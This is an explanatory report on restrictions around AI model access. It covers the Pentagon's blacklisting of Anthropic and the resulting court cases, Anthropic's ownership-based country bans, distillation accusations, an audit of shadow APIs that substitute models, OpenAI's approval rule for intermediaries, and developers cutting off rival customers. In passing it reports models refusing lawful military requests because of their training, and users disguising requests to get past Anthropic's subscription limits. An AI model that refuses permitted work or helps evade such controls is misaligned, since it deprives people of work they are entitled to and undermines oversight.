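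The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A military that builds its plans around Claude would have to guess what Anthropic might prohibit next. Another argument, from democratic authority, is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers have much say in what a private company trains its model to refuse. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a conservative think tank's response, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

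These are good reasons not to use Claude in a weapon system, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The same reasons apply to parts and services that contractors provide, but ending the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic would not keep Claude out of those. Lin suggested that ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors. The rule she cited is a weak example because it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include many uses of Claude. The Pentagon could still have written an exclusion into the relevant contracts without calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

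The first argument on Anthropic's side is that it told the Pentagon about its limits. The Pentagon had accepted them for two years and can plan around them. A hidden restriction is much more dangerous. If openness leads to a blacklisting, other suppliers have a reason to say less about what their models cannot safely do. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

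The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A rival's model may be just as hard to predict. Even if the rival signs a contract allowing all lawful uses, its model may still refuse lawful requests because of its training. The clause removes the legal uncertainty about what the Pentagon may request, but leaves much of the technical uncertainty about whether the model will comply. To reduce that, the Pentagon would have to test every model it buys for refusals, including those from suppliers that accept its terms.

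Lawyers have since considered which other companies the D.C. Circuit's reasoning might cover. National Law Review suggests that a software provider that can cut off a customer for non-payment could "deny" access within the meaning of FASCSA, and that one that can send updates could "manipulate" its product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks about a logistics firm that will not send staff into a war zone without protection. The government may never use the law this way, but almost every supplier sets some conditions, and the court's majority left officials a lot of discretion over which conditions to treat as a security risk.

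On the evidence in the two cases, the Pentagon had good reason to test Claude for refusals and to buy elsewhere if it wanted unrestricted use, but the evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a customer was very weak. The D.C. Circuit did not need such evidence because it held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive, though the label still implies one to people who have not read the statute. The judges doubted that the label had done much harm, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin thought little could be inferred from such figures because she had suspended most of the government's measures by then.

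### Who had to stop using Claude

Civilian agencies began to comply within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended every Anthropic model on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP". Over the following days, the Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products, Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that relied on Claude. Lin's order lists eight civilian agencies or departments that issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken steps that she did not consider final.

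Some agencies decided to stop using Anthropic's models before working out what they would lose. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers.

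It is less clear what replaced Claude. Within hours of the February break, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon, but its models may not have taken over the same tasks. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had just won business his own company had lost.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. While the cases continued, civilian agencies could therefore use Claude again, but Anthropic could not take new Pentagon contracts.

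Even the Pentagon's removal was incomplete. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. The Commerce Department's export order covered a later version two months afterward. The government also kept using Claude Gov after the designation, though the D.C. Circuit described its work with Anthropic as limited. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers argued to Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The 180 days ended on 1 September, and it is unclear how much of Claude was still running on Pentagon systems by then.

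For contractors, the ban operates mainly through a standard clause that prohibits the use of excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". A firm that uses Claude to write missile software clearly has to stop. It is less clear whether the same firm may use an accounting tool built on Claude, or a general office tool that some of its defence staff also use. Contractors have also received requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. According to National Law Review, some are likely to remove the products entirely rather than work out which uses the clause covers. Their caution would recreate part of the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

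Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling. After the September decision, National Law Review reported that Lin had granted a permanent injunction and that nothing further had happened in her case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its challenge. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than usual because of Henderson's dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. The petition was still pending in mid-November, and the FASCSA ban remained in force.

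## Barring users by country and ownership, and the reseller market

AI developers that try to keep a country out have to work out who is behind a customer. The Pentagon's ban gave contractors the reverse problem of working out whether Claude was somewhere in their supply chain. In 2024 developers mostly asked where the user was. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also asked who owns the user's employer. Both rules exclude people who still want the models, and a large market of resellers has grown up to supply them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new rules for that market.

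### From a customer's location to its owner

In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July. It had never officially sold its API in China, but many developers there were using it. They had about two weeks to find a replacement, and Chinese AI companies offered them discounts to switch. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said nothing had changed for its customers in China, so a Chinese firm's access depended partly on whether it bought from OpenAI or Microsoft.

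A location rule also doesn't stop a Chinese company from using a subsidiary abroad. A subsidiary in Singapore has a real Singapore address, bank card and internet connection, so it passes every check. In September 2025, Anthropic said that companies from restricted regions were using Claude through such subsidiaries, and extended its ban to organisations controlled from those regions "regardless of where they operate". The change took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who spent 15 years at international firms in China, told AFP that it was the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company, according to International Business Times' *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-owned Entities*.

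The 2025 announcement bars organisations if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported region. Direct or indirect ownership of more than 50% by companies headquartered there is only one example, so a company with a smaller Chinese shareholding could still be barred if that shareholding gave its owner control.

Anthropic set out the rule more fully in a policy that has been in force since 12 November 2026. It refuses service if any of these conditions is met:

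- The user is physically in an unsupported region.
- The user's organisation is incorporated or headquartered in one.
- People or organisations from one own a majority of the user's organisation, directly or indirectly.
- People or organisations from one control it in some other way.

Anthropic treats any country missing from its list of supported countries as unsupported. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen among those missing. When Anthropic bars an organisation, it bars all its staff, wherever they are. The policy covers the chatbot, the coding tools, the API, and Claude models that customers buy from cloud platforms and resellers.

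Anthropic announced the update on 8 October and called it a clarification of existing policy, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). That description is fair for control, which the 2025 announcement already mentioned. But the 2025 policy's 50% test counted only companies as owners, and the new policy also counts individuals.

### A Singapore company with a Chinese shareholder

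Suppose a small logistics software firm, Straits Ledger, is incorporated in Singapore and has its headquarters and all 40 staff there. Its programmers use Claude to write code, and whether they are allowed to depends on who owns the firm's shares.

| Who owns Straits Ledger | Location rule alone | September 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company based in Shenzhen holds 60% | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible |
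| The Shenzhen company holds exactly 50%, the Singaporean founders the rest | Eligible | Depends on who has control | Depends on who has control |
| The Shenzhen company holds 40% and appoints most of the board | Eligible | Probably ineligible | Ineligible |
| A Chinese citizen living in Singapore holds 60% | Eligible | Probably eligible | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because accounts of the policy differ. EconoTimes refers to owners in an unsupported region, which would leave the firm eligible because its owner lives in Singapore. 72news.ru refers to citizens of unsupported states, which would make the firm ineligible because of the owner's citizenship.

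Indirect ownership can be just as awkward. Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 70% of Straits Ledger. Multiplying the two figures gives the Shenzhen company a 42% interest in Straits Ledger. But each stake is a majority, so the Shenzhen company can normally choose the directors of both companies. It therefore clearly controls Straits Ledger under a test based on control, but the result of a test based on a percentage depends on how you calculate the indirect stake.

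If the Shenzhen company directly owns 60% of Straits Ledger, everyone there loses access to Claude at work, including a Singaporean programmer who has never been to China. She could presumably still pay for it privately, because she lives in a supported country. A Chinese citizen who works for an American firm in Chicago stays eligible under Anthropic's rule, but the US order on Fable 5 would have cut that person off unless they had permanent residency.

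A login from Singapore doesn't show whether a customer has a shareholder in Shenzhen, so Anthropic has to ask the customer who owns it. Even Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, its contract for schools, requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. A company register may show who holds the shares directly, but probably not a private agreement that gives a minority shareholder control of the board. The ownership rule should therefore work better against subsidiaries of large, well-known groups than against small firms whose owners want to conceal their ownership.

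### Security, law and competition

Anthropic gave three reasons for considering who owns a company. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and they would find it hard to refuse regardless of where they operate or what their staff want. Subsidiaries could use Claude to develop products that end up serving foreign militaries. They could also use distillation to train rival models and compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries.

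The legal argument is the best reason for an ownership test. A parent company under pressure in Shenzhen can demand whatever its Singapore subsidiary has, and the subsidiary's location offers little protection. The argument is much weaker for some other excluded countries. Anthropic says it excludes regions because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", but in its announcement it makes a detailed case only about authoritarian states such as China and does not explain why a bakery in Dubai owned by a family from Yemen poses a similar risk.

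Many ordinary users therefore lose access because of something they cannot change. A Chinese-owned hospital or game studio in Singapore is ineligible even if nobody suspects it of anything, and the announcement includes no way to seek an exemption. Anthropic could reply that it can't tell in advance which subsidiary will pass something on, and that an exemption process would require it to trust assurances from firms that may not be free to keep them. This is a reasonable answer for customers who could do real damage with the model, but the ban seems excessive for a game studio that wants help with dialogue.

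The other common objection is that the rule protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic listed competition among its reasons, so the commercial motive is real, but it doesn't show that the security reasons are a pretext. The rule also costs Anthropic money. An executive told the Financial Times that lost revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which was probably a few per cent of the company's annualised revenue at the time. Cook thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because Chinese groups had already been choosing local models. Anthropic gave up some income from customers it was unlikely to keep for long, and made competing slightly harder for future rivals.

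By 2026 Anthropic had another business reason to enforce its regional policy. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to remove customers who broke the policy. A company planning to go public has good reason to find such customers before its investors or regulators do.

### Accusations of distillation through false accounts

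Anthropic made its most detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on the answers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 (about 1% of the total) to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three.

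Anthropic also linked the campaigns to commercial resellers and said that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such a network may also serve ordinary customers, who can lose access when Anthropic shuts it down.

The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. OpenAI had publicly made a similar accusation in January 2025, saying that competitors, including Chinese ones, were constantly trying to distil leading American models. That September, in a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that its training data included web pages containing text from OpenAI's models. An outsider looking at the finished model would find it hard to tell whether such training was deliberate.

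OpenAI disclosed a different kind of campaign on 30 September 2026. According to Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), a coordinated group had tried to extract the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's models to use as training material. Users do not see this record, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning. The activity began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 accounts, and it later found a related group of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had completely stopped the activity by 28 July. It suspended or restricted accounts, tightened registration, and shared its findings with other developers and governments.

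The peak averages about four requests per account, so a check on individual accounts might miss the campaign. The peak is also about a thousandth of the volume that Anthropic reported, but volume may not be a good measure of harm. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved an open model's reasoning by training it on only 1,000 worked examples, with reasoning produced by a Google model. If the hidden record is more useful for training than an ordinary answer, 16,000 successful extractions could help a lot in training a model. OpenAI's figure counts requests that fitted the pattern, some of which may have failed.

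No independent body has published a check of either company's figures. The evidence consists of account records, payment details and network data that only the developers hold, and they can't easily publish it without exposing innocent customers or helping the next group avoid detection. The number of requests should be fairly reliable, since a developer can count its own traffic. It is harder to establish who sent them and why. A rival might send thousands of questions to compare the model with its own product, which OpenAI's policy allows. The developers could let an outside auditor examine a sample of the accounts in confidence. Until then, the only support for the claims about who sent the requests and why comes from companies with a strong interest in stricter rules against their Chinese competitors.

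### The market for resold access

Distillation accounts for only part of the demand for resellers. Many people use one because they live in a country the developer doesn't support, have no bank card it accepts, or want a lower price. Others live in supported countries and want a single account for many models. Resellers differ widely in how openly they operate.

OpenRouter, the best-known legitimate intermediary, connects customers to more than 400 models from over 80 providers, according to *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと* by the Japanese technology editor 一色. From OpenRouter's public charts, he calculated that weekly use grew about 23-fold in a year, to roughly 115 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) in the first week of September 2026. In August the payments company Stripe announced that it would buy OpenRouter, for about $7.5 billion according to the Chinese business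 site Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026). OpenRouter charges the same prices as the developers and takes a 5.5% fee when customers add credit.

Chinese entrepreneurs have built similar services. On 1 May 2026 Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron cryptocurrency network, launched b.ai, which offers Claude, GPT, Gemini and Chinese models through one account. Customers can log in with a blockchain identity and pay anonymously in cryptocurrency. Sun said he was subsidising use by at least 100,000 yuan a day. By early July b.ai had passed two million users. On the day b.ai launched, Fu Sheng, the chairman of Cheetah Mobile, announced EasyRouter, a service with more than 40 models at a 15% discount. He stressed compliance and said EasyRouter's connections to the developers were official.

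The bottom of the market consists of shadow APIs and individuals who sell access on shopping sites such as Xianyu. Huxiu reports that access from pools of accounts, many of them stolen, leaked or bought at a discount, sells for 5% to 30% of the official rate. The developer earns little or nothing from this trade. If it discovers the pool, it closes the accounts, and the buyers lose access they have already paid for.

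### An audit of 17 shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic audit of these services. It defines a shadow API as a service that sells proprietary models in places where the developer does not, uses its own credentials to reach them and does not disclose the source of its supply. This definition excludes OpenRouter and the official cloud platforms.

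The team looked for shadow APIs in published research. They collected 2,113 papers with public code from two leading AI conferences held in 2024 and found 92 projects that used a language-model API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other code that sent requests to the same addresses, and repeated the search until it found no new ones. They found 17 services and 187 papers in total, 116 of them from peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where access is restricted. This method finds services that are popular with researchers, who may not be typical of the market's customers.

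Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services in depth, and call them A, E and H. They requested the same eight models from each, which gave 24 endpoints (pairs of service and model). Between September and December 2025, they put the same questions to these endpoints and to the official APIs, three times each, and compared the results.

The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of them correctly through the official API but only about 37% through the shadow APIs. Through the worst of the three services, it scored 47.21 percentage points lower than through the official API. The widely reported figure of "up to 47.21%" is accurate but describes only this model on this test. On the maths and science tests, the average gap was 2.64 points for service E, 6.46 for H and 9.81 for A.

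The team used a method called fingerprinting to check which model was really answering. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions, chosen because models tend to answer them differently. Software compared the answers with a library of answers from known models and picked the closest match. An endpoint failed if that match was not the model the customer had requested.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed, which is the reported 45.83%. Another three matched the right model, but not closely. In six of the failures, the customer apparently received a weaker model.

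| Model requested | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | A and E |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat, which does not reason step by step | A and H |

The other five failures are less alarming because the closest match was a different model from the same developer, and sometimes a better one. At service H, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 mini looked like the full GPT-5. These customers still didn't get the model they had asked for, which matters a lot in research, but the term "fake model" is misleading when they got a better one at no extra charge.

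Fingerprinting can also be wrong. The team tested the method on six of its own endpoints, half of them with a substituted model. It was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged endpoints running the genuine model 3% of the time. At that rate, the expected number of false alarms among 24 endpoints is less than one. But the test covered only three kinds of substitution, and one of the real results looks odd. The endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition maths, where such a small model would normally do far worse. They were probably running a stronger model that the software misidentified.

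The two headline figures also describe different problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the 47-point drop, passed the fingerprint test at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model but reduced how much it reasoned before answering, which would save money. Huxiu attributes the poor results mainly to limits on each customer's use and to extra filtering, but the audit does not establish either cause. So a buyer who checks only the model's identity could still get very poor answers.

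Buyers can't rely on price as a sign of quality either. Across the 24 endpoints, price had no measurable relationship with the loss of accuracy, though with so few endpoints the analysis could have missed a weak one. Service A sold Gemini 2.0 Flash at more than seven times the official rate and GPT-5 at the official rate, and both endpoints failed the fingerprint test.

### The risks for buyers

The most obvious risk is a wrong answer from a model that the user has good reason to trust. A doctor who knows that Gemini 2.5 Flash does well on medical exams may not realise that the version from a reseller fails most of the questions. Researchers can also publish false results about a named model. On one standard test of whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs, so a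 safety researcher using a shadow API would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

The seller can also read everything that passes through, including passwords, customer records and unpublished code. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a second paper cited by Huxiu, tested 28 paid resellers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into the answers, 17 tried to take Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one stole cryptocurrency from them. Most of the services did none of these things during the study, but a single malicious answer could harm a programmer whose AI agent runs code automatically.

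Openly run intermediaries have had problems too. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos put unique links and credentials into about two million prompts to see whether anyone would use them. Someone did, which meant that someone had read the prompts, including some sent under a promise that nobody would store them. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter removed three of the companies that run models for it and withdrew the no-storage label from 125 endpoints until they pass new checks.

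ITHome's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, citing BleepingComputer, says OpenRouter removed three providers, Together AI, Phala and Novita, after prompts and keys leaked. Network Security Magazine says OpenRouter named nobody, and that these three had published their own disclosures, with no confirmed link to the removals. OpenRouter says its own systems were not breached. It notified customers who might be affected, which an anonymous seller is much less likely to do.

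Customers of a shadow API have almost nobody to complain to. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 audited services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the paper was finished, which stranded researchers mid-project. The developer has no contract with the services' customers, so if it closes the account that a shadow API relies on, any notice or right of appeal goes to the account holder.

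### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI announced new rules for intermediaries on 21 October 2026, effective 20 November. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform" or another service through which third parties can "directly access OpenAI models" needs prior review and approval. OpenAI gives model routers and AI gateways as examples.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that an intermediary, once approved, must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with any problems and align its enforcement with that of other services. Huxiu takes the last duty to mean that a user blocked by one intermediary should not be able to sign up with another. That would require intermediaries to share some way of recognising a user, and a mistaken ban could then cut someone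 off from every approved route at once. OpenAI says it will reconsider a restriction if someone's conduct or safeguards change enough to resolve the original concern, but it has given few details of how this would work.

An app does not need approval just because it uses an OpenAI model for its own features. The drafting app in the earlier example is exempt because its users get a shorter letter, not general access to the model, though its maker must still follow the rest of the policy. A chat app that passes on whatever the user types is harder to classify, because direct access to the model is almost its only feature. Companies may also be unaffected if their existing contracts expressly permit what they do. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* confirms that such permissions continue to apply.

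From 12 November, Anthropic's usage policy forbids people to profit from personal accounts, resell subscriptions through third-party services or misrepresent who the end users are, according to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). Anthropic may warn offenders, slow their access, suspend them or cut them off. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note from the law firm Marks & Clerk, points out that the policy also binds people who use Claude through another company's product, so a business could be held responsible for what its own customers do.

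Huxiu considers how the main intermediaries are likely to fare under OpenAI's rule, but quotes no response from any of them. OpenRouter seems most likely to win approval because it is an established company that already screens requests and discloses where it sends them. EasyRouter could probably apply too, if its founder is right about its official connections. b.ai faces a harder choice because it attracted customers by offering anonymity, and it can hardly investigate misuse or coordinate bans without some way to tell its users apart. Huxiu expects b.ai to either change fundamentally or stop offering GPT.

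### Safeguards and revenue

Huxiu argues that OpenAI is protecting its income as well as its safeguards, because resellers that charge 5% to 30% of the official price take customers who might otherwise pay full price. Huxiu also suggests that OpenAI would license intermediaries rather than shut them down because they reach people it can't serve directly. Huxiu presents part of this as speculation. The licensing explanation would also require OpenAI to overlook where an approved intermediary's customers live, contrary to its own regional restrictions.

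The point about cheap resale is correct but explains little about the approval rule. OpenAI already prohibited reselling account credentials, and sellers who use stolen accounts won't apply for approval. The rule mainly affects intermediaries that operate openly, and they often pay OpenAI full price. OpenRouter's customers therefore cost OpenAI little revenue when they use GPT.

A router's customers can switch to a rival's model by changing a single line of code, which is a bigger commercial threat to OpenAI than a discount. An approval requirement gives OpenAI power over the companies that make switching easy. It could delay a router that promotes competitors, or demand information about its customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done either, but its usage policy sets no deadline or criteria for approval, so a rejected company would struggle to show that the reason was commercial.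 Approval could also protect the largest routers from new competitors who can't afford the compliance work.

The case for some kind of check is still strong. The audit and the Dragos test are independent evidence that customers can't see what an intermediary does with their requests, and that some intermediaries abuse this. If OpenAI published its criteria, decided within a fixed time and let an outside body hear appeals, it would keep most of the safety benefit and have much less opportunity to favour itself.

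OpenAI's commercial interest is plainer in the same policy's ban on using its models to train others. OpenAI justifies the ban on safety grounds, saying that distillation can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. But this clause covers only models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own, regardless of their safeguards. A rule written only for safety would depend on what safeguards the new model had, whether or not it competed with OpenAI.

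## Developers that cut off competitors and business customers

Many companies that buy access to a model also compete with its developer. A coding tool that runs on Claude or GPT competes with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a rival AI company may buy the tool. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each cut off such customers or threatened to.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, became popular partly because users could choose between models from several developers, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Claude Code and Codex. The purchase closed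 on 14 August.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Its reasons were that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI added that its upcoming model, Astra, gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its technology.

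OpenAI called its 76 days' notice the maximum that the contract provided. A supplier can normally give as much notice as it likes, but this contract let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed hands. The purchase closed exactly 90 days before 12 November, and OpenAI might have lost the right to cancel if it had waited much longer.

Musk replied, "I couldn't care less." Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who now works for SpaceX, was more conciliatory. He said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", and that the two companies were talking. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that within hours Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic competes with both companies but was also a SpaceX partner.

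Cursor's users could keep using GPT by connecting Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts and paying the standard API price. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also lists access through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. But Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) points out that several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models supplied through Cursor.

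The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI announced a temporary extension with no end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November. Two days later OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that brought the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, to the tool. Users kept the older models throughout, but for three months they had to plan for losing them, and OpenAI had ruled out supplying new ones.

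### Distrust of Musk and competition with Codex

OpenAI had better grounds for distrust than most developers that accuse a rival of distillation, because Musk had admitted the violation under oath. A coding tool handles both the user's questions and the model's answers, which a rival needs for training. Cancelling the contract would have reduced this risk, mainly by reducing the number of users, but would not have removed it, because SpaceX's software would still have handled the questions and answers of users who brought their own OpenAI accounts.

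The decision also suited OpenAI commercially. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that it turned model access into a "competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. But only 5% of traffic was at stake, so the damage to Cursor would probably have been modest. Cursor also had a replacement in Grok 4.5, which SpaceX had released in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX trained the model alongside Cursor and offered it on every Cursor plan, though not at first in the EU. Musk claimed that it was in the same class as Anthropic's Opus models.

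The December agreement is some evidence that the distrust was real. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams. If OpenAI feared distillation, you would expect it to want a technical control on the use of outputs. But neither company has described the protections or, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), disclosed the financial terms.

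The reversal may have had other reasons. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Nobody has confirmed either explanation.

### Anthropic's restrictions on Windsurf and OpenAI

In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was seeking to buy the coding tool Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, although Windsurf was willing to pay for it.

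Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Windsurf stopped offering Claude to free users, looked for other sources of capacity for paying users, and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. Users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts.

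OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of the company and announced that Windsurf again had full access to Claude. Anthropic had therefore restricted a customer over an acquisition that never happened. OpenAI at least waited for SpaceX to complete its purchase of Cursor before giving Cursor notice. Anthropic may really have been short of computing power, but that does not explain why Windsurf in particular had to lose its share.

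Later that summer, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to the Claude API. WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that this had happened that week, and mentioned no notice period. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rival models was standard industry practice and that its own API remained available to Anthropic. The cutoff did not directly affect the public, because ChatGPT does not run on Claude.

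Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception is sensible but hard to police, because if OpenAI's engineers give Claude and an unfinished GPT model the same programming tasks, they learn both how the two compare and where GPT needs work. The exception was evidently workable for safety tests, since the two companies published evaluations of each other's models later that month.

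### Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools

Anthropic's 2026 limits on coding tools affected individual programmers directly. Its consumer plans cost up to $200 a month and can include far more use of Claude than the same money buys through the API. Some programmers used these plans with OpenCode, a free coding agent that competes with Claude Code, by making OpenCode's requests look as if they came from Claude Code.

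In January 2026, without advance notice, Anthropic blocked its subscribers from using OpenCode and other tools that disguised their requests. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said these requests made problems hard to diagnose. Automatic filters had also banned some users' accounts, and Anthropic reversed the bans it considered mistaken. OpenAI, by contrast, let its subscribers use OpenCode.

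On 3 April Anthropic told subscribers that from the next day their plans would no longer cover outside tools such as OpenClaw, a popular agent that can work through tasks all day. It said it had not designed subscriptions for such heavy use. Subscribers could keep using these tools if they paid by usage, and Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

The cost argument is reasonable, because a fixed price works only if most customers use much less than the maximum. Still, one day's notice was very short for people who had built their work around an agent. The rule also favours Claude Code, because its users keep the fixed price while people who use Claude through a rival tool pay for every request. If high use were the only concern, Anthropic could have set the same limit for every tool.

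### Termination clauses and bans on competition

The five days' notice Windsurf received looks inconsistent with the 30 days in Anthropic's standard commercial terms. However, Anthropic reduced Windsurf's capacity rather than announcing the end of its contract, and the two companies may have privately agreed to different terms.

OpenAI's standard business terms of late 2023 gave a customer 30 days to correct a serious breach. OpenAI could act sooner if the law required it, if there was a security risk or a credible risk of harm, or if the customer had repeatedly or seriously violated its policies. It promised reasonable efforts to warn the customer first. Cursor, as a large customer, had a custom contract with a change-of-control clause. That clause let OpenAI end the contract because of who had bought Cursor, without having to show that Cursor had done anything wrong.

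TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI normally gives customers six months' notice before it retires a model. Even Cursor, with 76 days, got less notice than that.

Both developers also restrict competition by their customers. Anthropic's terms go further than OpenAI's ban on training competing models by forbidding customers to use its services to build "a competing product or service" of any kind. Read literally, this could cover Cursor, whose product competes with Claude Code. Anthropic plainly doesn't apply the clause that way, since it offered Cursor more computing power, but a customer in Cursor's position depends partly on Anthropic's restraint.

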